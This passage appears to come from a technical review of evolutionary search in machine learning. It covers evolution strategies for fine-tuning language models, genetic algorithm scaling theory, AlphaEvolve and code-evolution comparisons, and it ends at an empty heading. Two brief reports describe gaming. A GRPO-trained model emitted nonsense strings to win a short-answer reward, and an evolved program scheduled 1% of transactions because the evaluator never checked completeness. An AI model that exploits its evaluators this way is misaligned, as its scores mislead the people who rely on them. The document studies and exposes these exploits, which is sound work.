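DiCode, a later system from some of the same researchers, uses generated environments only as practice for one game. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write levels for Craftax, a survival and combat game set in program-generated worlds. When choosing which levels to build on, DiCode gives priority to those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, so, like POET's filter, it favors levels that are neither too easy nor too hard.

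DiCode raised the average score in Craftax by 17% over the strongest alternative, and its agents won some late-game fights that agents trained by other methods never won. Mitsides and colleagues first had to correct the agents' tendency to collect easy points early in the game and ignore the goal of the practice level. They added a bonus for reaching that goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the full game. Because the aim is always to play Craftax better, these results show progress on a fixed objective rather than open-endedness.

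The same method can produce exercises for language models. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve questions that are difficult but solvable for the model in training. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), a model repeatedly attempts generated tasks and trains on its successful attempts, and no person writes a task or solution during the run. But people wrote the environments that the tasks come from, so the range of possible tasks has a limit much like the one that stopped the original POET.

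## Evolving the weights of large neural networks

Since 2025, researchers have used evolution strategies to improve language models with up to 14 billion weights. POET had used one to train much smaller networks, with two layers of 40 neurons. Many researchers assumed that trial and selection could not cope with billions of weights, and they had a theoretical reason. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, points out that on simple landscapes with N parameters, progress per generation falls as 1/N.

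### One step of an evolution strategy

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network. An evolution strategy estimates the gradient from scores alone. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the update as:

θ_new = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

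Here θ is the list of weights and each εᵢ is a list of random numbers of the same length. The search tests the weights θ + σεᵢ and records their score Fᵢ. The constant σ sets the size of the perturbations, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, both now at 0, and its score is 10 − (x − 2)² − (y − 1)². The current score is 5. With σ = 0.5, four perturbations might give these results:

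| Perturbation ε | Weights tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 7.5 |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 5.5 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 |

Multiplying each perturbation by its score and adding the results gives (8, 4). Dividing by nσ = 2 gives (4, 2), which equals the gradient at the starting point. With α = 0.2, the weights move to (0.8, 0.4) and the score rises to 8.2, higher than the score of any of the four candidates.

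With only the first two perturbations, the estimate would have been (6, 6), which still points uphill, but partly sideways. The sideways error grows with the number of weights, because each perturbation also moves the network randomly in every direction at right angles to the gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated the size of this error for an evenly sloping landscape, with the scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For d weights and N perturbations, the average step along the gradient is α, while the typical sideways movement is α√((d − 1)/N). With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Halving the sideways part takes four times as many perturbations.

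Those extra perturbations are easy to test in parallel, since no candidate depends on another's result. Salimans and colleagues also removed most of the communication between processors by giving each one the others' random seeds, so that it can regenerate their perturbations. The processors exchange only one score per candidate, whereas gradient methods must exchange a number for every weight.

### The results of 2017

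Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested the speed-up on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. Reaching a set score took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. With 80 times as many cores, training was about 66 times as fast, based on these rounded times. As with MAP-Elites on graphics processors, the extra hardware shortened the search but did not improve the result.

They also trained networks to play 51 Atari video games from the screen image. Training used a billion frames per game and took about an hour on 720 cores. They compared the results with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that trains an agent by making rewarded actions more likely. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28, with about the same amount of computation. It needed three to ten times as much game experience to match A3C on most games, but it avoided the computation that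 backpropagation requires.

Salimans and colleagues found the method unreliable until they changed the networks so that small perturbations produced different behaviour. Larger networks then did slightly better than smaller ones on average. The researchers argued that a problem's difficulty depends on its intrinsic dimension, not on the number of weights in the model. For example, feeding every input to a simple linear model twice doubles the number of weights but does not make the problem harder.

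An evolution strategy still estimates a gradient. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a plain genetic algorithm, which doesn't, on networks with more than four million weights. In each generation, the algorithm took the best of about 1,000 networks as parents and made copies with random noise added to every weight. It also kept the best network unchanged and used no recombination. On 13 Atari games, it did roughly as well as the evolution strategy and two reinforcement-learning methods, A3C and DQN.

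Such and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with random sampling, and they reran the algorithm with six times the budget. The table shows results for five of the games.

| Game | Random sampling, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 1 billion | Genetic algorithm, 6 billion | DQN, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 | 797 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 | 7,259 |
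| Venture | 488 | 969 | 1,422 | 163 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 850 | 5,861 |
| Assault | 649 | 714 | 814 | 4,280 |

The genetic algorithm beat random sampling on every game, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Random sampling beat DQN on three games, which suggests some of these games were easier than they looked. With six times the budget, the genetic algorithm improved on all 13 games and was still improving on most of them at the end. Among the 12 games with positive scores, the median gain was about 40%. Two budgets are too few to tell which kind of curve the scores follow.

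The humanoid was much harder for the genetic algorithm, which took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and produced a slightly worse gait.

### Thirty candidates for billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights by perturbing every weight. Fine-tuning adjusts a model after its main training, which here had used backpropagation. Each generation had only 30 candidates. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies needed thousands.

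The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The group compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The table gives accuracy for the Qwen2.5 models.

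| Weights | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |

The evolution strategy also performed best on three Llama models. All methods tested the same total number of answers, and in most cases the evolution strategy needed less than 20% of them to match reinforcement learning.

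In a second task, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce brief strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. It never did this when trained with the evolution strategy, even without a penalty, but the group ran each setting only four times.

Other researchers have not reproduced such a large advantage. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), the evolution strategy came within three to four percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it. Differences in how the two groups implemented and tuned GRPO may explain the disagreement. The study also found that models fine-tuned by evolution lost some of their earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that models largely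 kept these abilities with suitable settings, and attributed the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets.

Ba and colleagues also gave both methods the same amount of computation, with 32 perturbations per step for the evolution strategy and eight answers per question for GRPO. GRPO raised the accuracy of a single answer more, but the evolution strategy did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. After training on school mathematics, GRPO left models worse than before on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the model gets one attempt or many. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the two methods can reach similar accuracy through different changes to the weights, so equal scores do not show that the resulting agents have the same goals.

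The necessary population doesn't seem to grow with the model. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller populations. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on two tasks with only two candidates per generation, once they stopped rescaling the scores. With two candidates, rescaling always turns the scores into +1 and −1, so a trivial difference in score moves the weights as far as a large one. They don't claim that two candidates are always enough.

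### A million candidates at once

In an ordinary evolution strategy, every candidate has its own complete set of weights, and a graphics processor spends much of its time moving them in and out of memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, which avoids this by giving each perturbation a simpler structure. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a full perturbation needs a million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead multiply a column of 1,000 random numbers by a row of 1,000, which produces all million values from only 2,000 random numbers. The processor applies the shared weights for all candidates in one efficient multiplication, then adds a correction for each candidate that takes little compute.

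On models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times as fast, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model on the same hardware. Each perturbation is restricted, but their weighted sum isn't, so the search can still change the weights in any direction. The loss of accuracy is also small. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the simpler perturbations raise the sampling variance for a layer of this size by about 0.4%.

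Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL on RWKV-7 language models. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained with EGGROLL on one graphics processor, reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% with GRPO in the same time. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on school mathematics when training a model with 7 billion weights on eight processors. After 12 hours of EGGROLL training on 32 processors, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size. RWKV models are well suited to EGGROLL because they use little memory for each candidate, which leaves room for more candidates. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well.

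All of these models had already learned language through backpropagation. In another experiment, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch by evolution alone. The six-layer network used only 8-bit integers and learned to predict the next character of a text. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 while keeping the amount of text per step the same. The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones.

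The largest population needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, for a loss about 5% lower. The comparison is also between two kinds of network, and the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser than most language models use. Evolution can evidently turn extra compute into better results when text is scarce, but it needs a lot of it. Sarkar and colleagues credit Andreas Kirsch with finding that the loss followed a logarithmic curve in the number of integer operations. That trend must eventually end, because the loss can't fall below zero.

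Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, also measured how results change with compute, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They considered the space of weights too large to search, so they evolved a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given image. For each training image, they searched for activations that led to the correct label. The loss fell with larger populations and with more generations.

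The study then used gradient descent to train a network to produce the evolved activations. The network's accuracy on new images rose with the amount of search, then leveled off. In the main comparison it reached 61.6%, against 62.3% for ordinary training, and the gap was wider when both methods also trained on altered copies of the images. The falling loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search used the correct answer for every image and, beyond some point, better activations no longer produced a better network. The study also can't show how evolution scales with the number of weights, because it didn't evolve the weights.

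### Why the number of weights matters less than expected

Dailey and colleagues found that an evolution strategy can improve a network even when no candidate is better than its parent. This happened for much of each run when they fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 candidates per generation.

This can happen because random perturbations in so many dimensions all have almost the same length. Each one damages the finely tuned network by a similar amount, so the damage hardly affects the candidates' ranking, which still reflects how far each one moved along the gradient. Averaging then keeps the shared useful direction and cancels much of the rest. Smaller perturbations produced some candidates that beat the parent, but the run made less progress overall because noise hid the small differences in score.

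Large mutations handicap a genetic algorithm more than an evolution strategy, because a genetic algorithm needs at least one good candidate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a test on an artificial landscape with 128 parameters, some of which had ripples that lowered the score. The genetic algorithm never found the target region when 32 or more parameters had ripples, and a larger population helped little. When the ripples were shallow, the evolution strategy found the region in all 24 runs, even with ripples in all 128 parameters.

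With small mutations, the two methods are much more alike. Whitelam analysed an elitist genetic algorithm in which one parent produces M mutated copies, and the best copy replaces the parent unless its loss is higher. If the mutations are small and the landscape is smooth, a copy's loss depends almost entirely on how far it has moved along the gradient, so selection picks the copy that has moved furthest downhill. That copy's sideways movements are random and average out to zero over many runs. The algorithm therefore follows the gradient on average, with noise in each run, although it never calculates the gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) had already established a similar result for a search that tests one mutation at a time.

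The average downhill step is proportional to the largest of M normally distributed draws, so it grows slowly with M, as the best of n independent samples does with n. With 100 copies per generation, progress per generation is about six times as fast as with one copy. With 10,000 copies, it is about 50% faster than with 100. A larger population saves time on parallel hardware, but a single copy per generation gives the most progress per evaluation.

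Sideways noise does no harm where the landscape is flat, but it raises the loss where the landscape curves upwards. Whitelam estimated how much this slows the search. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the curvatures in the landscape's N principal directions, and λmax the largest. For one copy per generation, gradient descent lowers the loss per step by more than the genetic algorithm does, by a factor of about:

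2π × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N) / λmax

If all the curvatures are equal, the formula gives 2πN, and the pessimists are right. But in real neural networks, a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. Researchers have found that the kth largest curvature falls roughly as k^(−a), with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. The table applies the formula to two sizes of network.

| Exponent a | Slowdown with 1 million weights | Slowdown with 1 billion weights |
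|---|---|---|
| 0 (all curvatures equal) | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| 0.8 | 470 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 130 |
| 1.3 | 24 | 25 |

When a is above 1, adding weights hardly changes the slowdown. This makes precise what Salimans and colleagues meant by intrinsic dimension, and it may explain why a search over billions of weights is possible. Whitelam calls it a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes that the landscape curves upwards in every direction and keeps the same curvature. Real networks often violate this assumption. His simulations agreed with the formula, but they used artificial landscapes that met the assumption. A search with a 25- to 2,000-fold slowdown also still takes a lot of compute, and Whitelam sees no need for genetic algorithms where gradient descent works well.

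Sarkar and colleagues proved that the expected update in evolution strategies approaches the true gradient as the number of weights d grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A perturbation's length is about σ√d, so this condition requires the whole perturbation to get shorter as d grows.

### The same traps as gradient descent

A search that follows the gradient on average also tends to stop where gradient descent stops. This is often harmless for networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. Whitelam cites findings that most flat points with a high loss are saddles, from which some direction still leads down, and that true local minima tend to have a low loss. The theory covers only small mutations, so a genetic algorithm with larger ones could sometimes escape points where gradient descent gets stuck. Such et al. suggest this may be why their genetic algorithm beat gradient methods on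 some Atari games.

A misleading score can make the trap much worse. Such and colleagues put a simulated robot in a maze and rewarded it for ending close to the goal, measured in a straight line through the walls. The most direct route led into a dead end. Their genetic algorithm, evolving a network of more than four million weights, got stuck there. The evolution strategy did worse, and two reinforcement-learning methods also failed. They then ran the genetic algorithm with novelty search, which ignores the reward and selects robots that end in places few others have reached. That version reached the goal with a network of the same size.

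## Evolving programs with a language model as the source of mutations

Most of the searches described so far changed their candidates at random. Random changes suit lists of numbers and simple expression trees, but they usually stop ordinary program code from running. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor, AlphaEvolve, use a language model to write the changes instead. Both have improved on known results in mathematics. But language models are trained on a lot of code and mathematics, so prompting the model enough times might have produced the same programs without evolution.

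### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies an evaluator, a working program to start from and usually some instructions. The starting program can be very crude, and comments in its code mark the parts that may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs for inspiration.
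2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with the instructions.
3. Have a language model propose edits to the parent. Each edit consists of a passage to find and the text that should replace it.
4. Apply the edits, score the new program with the evaluator, and store promising results in the database.

In one example, the parent program trains a network that classifies images with 86.2% accuracy. The language model edits the program to use a larger network and a different training method that guards against overfitting. Random mutation would almost never make two such changes at once and leave the program working.

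The database also preserves variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses techniques such as MAP-Elites and islands (populations that evolve separately) to balance a program's score against features such as its length and complexity.

FunSearch runs a simpler version of the same loop. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

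| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can change | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and other material |
| Effect of larger language models | No benefit | Better results |
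| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |

The number of sampled programs thus fell by a factor of roughly a thousand. Better language models explain only part of this drop, because AlphaEvolve also puts more information in its prompts and can evaluate each program for much longer. Because of the longer evaluations, compute fell by a smaller factor than the number of programs. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing a single candidate.

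### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

Google also used the system on its own computers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. A faster matrix multiplication routine cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

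Some of this evidence suggests that inheritance mattered. The program that found the new matrix algorithms took 15 mutations to evolve, which changed many parts of its ancestor, including the optimiser, the loss function and the initial weights. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues removed evolution, the extra information in the prompts, or the ability to edit whole files, and when they used weaker language models.

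### What compute bought on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction for most of them and improved on it for several.

AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for constructions, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and its score is the quality of the construction it finds. A single slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, before programs that make fine adjustments replace them.

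Georgiev and colleagues tested the effect of compute on one problem, an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. They compared the average of 100 runs using two parallel threads with the average of 10 runs using 20 threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner but needed more language-model calls in total. The experiment shows how to reach a known level faster, but not how much better the result would be with ten times the compute.

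They also compared a strong language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls are equally long, it reached the same result for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price, and beating the record cost only a few dollars. But on a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so more samples don't always make up for a weaker model.

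AlphaEvolve worked best where the score rose smoothly towards good solutions, and sometimes struggled elsewhere, as evolutionary search did on the Needle function. A count of model calls leaves out the human work, which varied between projects. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem, while in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

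### AlphaEvolve in 2026

AlphaEvolve has become a commercial product. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for discovering algorithms, searching for mathematical objects and solving hard combinatorial problems. Open alternatives now come close to it or do better on some tasks. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Other systems have since passed several of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records, including the three in a table below.

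General-purpose language models have meanwhile solved a different kind of open problem. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models resolved many of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. An internal OpenAI model, Astra, produced ten further results, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a long-standing question in algebra. AlphaEvolve is better suited to problems where a program can measure how good an attempt is, which is rarely possible in a useful way for a half-finished proof.

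Some newer systems keep the evolutionary loop but give the language model more to do in each step. The University of Virginia's *Module*, a set of course notes on coding agents, describes AVO, which NVIDIA introduced in March 2026. In AlphaEvolve, the model receives a prompt once and returns an edit. AVO replaces that single model call with a coding agent that can test its edit, read the results and try again before it submits a program. Other agents go further and rewrite their own code.

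### Sampling with the same budget

The success of these systems could be due to evolution or to the language model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tested this in four domains: mathematical bounds, rules for combinatorial optimisation, machine learning competitions, and scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. Each domain had a budget set in money, evaluations or hours.

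In each domain, at least one of two baselines matched or beat the evolutionary system. One baseline samples programs independently, and the other samples them sequentially, showing the model some earlier programs that ran. Neither favours high-scoring programs until the end, when it returns the best one.

For the mathematical bounds, every method had a budget of $20 per problem to use on Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

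A search with a small budget can miss better solutions, as the results on the kissing number problem show. The problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. The comparison also used only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, which is weak evidence for ranking methods whose results vary a lot between runs.

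The choice of search space mattered much more than the choice of method. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and got no further. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With another $20 each, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. The researchers had to reformulate the problem themselves because these systems don't change their own evaluators.

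Hints in the prompt can also make a search method look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known result and advice about where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

The tests of scaffolds are harder to interpret. The searches evaluated each scaffold only three times on a set of competition mathematics problems, so they tended to select scaffolds that had scored well by chance. On new problems, the scaffolds from every search did worse than a majority vote among several answers. The tie between evolution and sampling is weak evidence about either method because chance influenced the selection so heavily.

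### Keeping only the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* examines a method between the baselines and a full evolutionary system. Hill Sampling keeps only the best program found so far. Each round, it asks a language model for 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, and the best edited version replaces the current program if it scores at least as well. This is an evolutionary search with a single parent, like the one that solved OneMax, except that the language model makes the mutations.

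The paper covers three of the nine mathematical problems, so its best results fit beside those from *Simple Baselines*.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | Hill Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
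| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.38090 |

On each problem, AlphaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve did better than both sampling baselines, which supports the paper's objection that simple sampling isn't always enough. But the baselines did better than ShinkaEvolve and Hill Sampling on sums and differences of sets. The methods also used different language models and budgets. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Hill Sampling used smaller open models, with up to about 36,000 calls.

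The paper's own experiments compare methods fairly because every method uses the same model and number of calls. Hill Sampling beat repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, on circle packing, and it also found the best program on Erdős' problem. On sums and differences of sets, the methods didn't differ significantly. The starting program for that problem searched only whole numbers below 250, but the best known sets may contain numbers in the millions. With a different model, no starting program and a hint about the size of the sets, the score rose from about 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%. This again suggests that the search space had limited the score.

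These results favour deriving new programs from a good one, but not more elaborate ways of managing the population. On Erdős' problem, the researchers tried adding archives of earlier programs, deliberately varied parents, separate subpopulations and several programs per prompt. None of these helped significantly, and most made the results worse. But variety may matter more on other problems, because Erdős' problem needed the fewest rounds of improvement of the three, and preserving several lines of descent should matter most in a long search with many dead ends.

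The researchers also used an evolution strategy to change the language model's weights during the search. The average program improved, but the best one got worse. A search for one exceptional program benefits from rare successes, and training for a higher average can make those successes even rarer.

### Network controllers that kept improving

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, found a clearer advantage for evolution. They evolved programs that divide the capacity of a simulated 5G network among several services. Four of the services have guaranteed speeds, and their signals fade at different times. There is never enough capacity to meet all four guarantees, so the program has to choose which to meet.

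The researchers ran each method ten times with the same small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and allowed up to 64 programs per run. With prompting alone, the model wrote 64 programs independently. With evolution, it wrote 16 programs, then made four mutations in each of 12 rounds, always using parents from the best four programs. The researchers then tested the winning programs on 200 new simulations.

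| Method | Average score on new simulations |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Rule written by the researchers | 0.613 |
| Evolution starting from that rule | 0.677 |

Prompting gained little after the first few draws, while evolution was still improving when the budget ran out. The scores varied widely between runs, and the difference between the first two rows is only about twice its standard error. Mutation prompts were also longer than prompts for new programs, so evolution probably used more compute. But giving prompting more samples might not have closed the gap, since its curve had almost flattened.

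Evolution also missed easy improvements. One of the evolved controllers overestimated the capacity of a good signal fivefold. When the researchers corrected one number in its code, its score on the simulations used for the search rose from 0.32 to 0.73. The search was therefore far from the limit of what such programs could do. The starting program also mattered. A 40-line program that scored 0.20 evolved to an average of 0.56, while a 134-line program that scored 0.30 reached only 0.39. The two programs differed in more than length, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

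### Splitting a budget between runs and iterations

All of these comparisons give each method a fixed budget. A user could, for example, use it all on one long run or split it among several and keep the best result. Suppose two methods have each completed four runs, with the following best scores so far.

| Method | After 10 proposals | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 8, 8, 9, 9 |
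| Erratic | 2, 4, 6, 9 | 3, 4, 6, 9 | 3, 5, 6, 9 |

A budget of 40 proposals allows one run of 40, two runs of 20 or four runs of 10. The expected score for one run of 40 is the average of the last column. For two runs of 20, it is the average of the better score in each of the six possible pairs of runs. For the erratic method, those better scores are 4, 6, 9, 6, 9 and 9, which average 7.2.

| Split | Steady | Erratic |
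|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 40 proposals | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 2 runs of 20 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 runs of 10 | 4 | 9 |

With one long run each, the steady method wins 8.5 to 5.8. If each method splits the budget across runs in its own best way, the erratic one wins 9 to 8.5. Both comparisons use the same budget and data.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, did this calculation for three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each system 40 times per task for 200 iterations, then worked out the expected best score for every combination of runs and iterations. The best split depended on the system, the task and the budget. On PRISM, a task that involves scheduling requests to language models, with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The choice made little difference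 to the score in this case, though, as EvoX scored 26.254 with one full run and 26.256 with the best of 40.

The ranking of the systems changed more noticeably on two other tasks. One is the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other is Cloudcast, where the goal is to plan cheap data transfers. Higher scores are better on both.

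| Task | System | Expected score, one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (× 10⁻²) | AdaEvolve | 3.04 | 3.50 |
| | EvoX | 2.96 | 3.52 |
| | OpenEvolve | 2.93 | 3.39 |
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| | EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

AdaEvolve leads on both tasks after one run, but EvoX leads after 40, having started in last place on Cloudcast. Most papers report between one and three runs, so more runs might change many published rankings.

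More runs also find more faults in the evaluator. On a database transaction scheduling task, AdaEvolve's best score was more than four times as high as any earlier result. The winning program scheduled only one out of every 100 transactions. This scored well because the evaluator never checked that the schedule was complete. Only two of the 40 runs found this trick, so someone who ran AdaEvolve once would probably have missed it.

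### Counting tokens

The compute needed for 8,000 proposals also differs between systems. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) in 600 runs of the same three systems. A proposal took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task. An independent sample took only 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt contains the task description but no earlier programs.

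A budget of 23 million tokens therefore covers about 1,000 proposals from OpenEvolve or about 4,600 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. Earlier comparisons usually gave both methods the same number of attempts, so sampling got roughly a sixth of the compute.

Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens and removed programs that exploited the evaluators. The table shows evolution's score divided by independent sampling's score, as a range across the three systems.

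| Task | Evolution relative to sampling |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues explain that this problem offers a long series of possible improvements, so editing a good program keeps making it better. On the other tasks, writing a new program was almost as good and much cheaper. The check for exploits changed the results more than the change of unit did. Before the check, AdaEvolve appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 on transaction scheduling, but afterwards the factor was only 1.02. The check also found that a leading EvoX program on Cloudcast had understated its costs, so part of EvoX's rise to first place in the earlier comparison may be an artefact.

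These results came from runs with the language model GPT-5 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution did much better on the other three tasks, and it beat sampling by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. So the benefit of evolution depends on the model as well as the task.

The comparison also depends on the token budget. Oved and colleagues had to stop it when they ran out of independent samples, at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, although a full set of evolutionary runs used 194 million on average. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the result by only 0% to 3.6%, while the evolutionary systems were still improving, so their advantage would probably have grown with a larger budget. Sampling is a strong alternative when the budget is small, but it seems to level off first, as it did for the network controllers.

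Evolutionary search can also use fewer tokens per proposed program. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have the language model write several different programs in one response, so they only need to send the earlier programs once. If the prompt takes 15,000 tokens and each new program takes 3,000, five separate calls use 90,000 tokens, while one call that returns five programs uses 30,000. Their system varies the number of programs per call, increasing it when a population has stopped improving. They report better results than comparable systems for the same spending on model calls.

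### Fitted scaling laws

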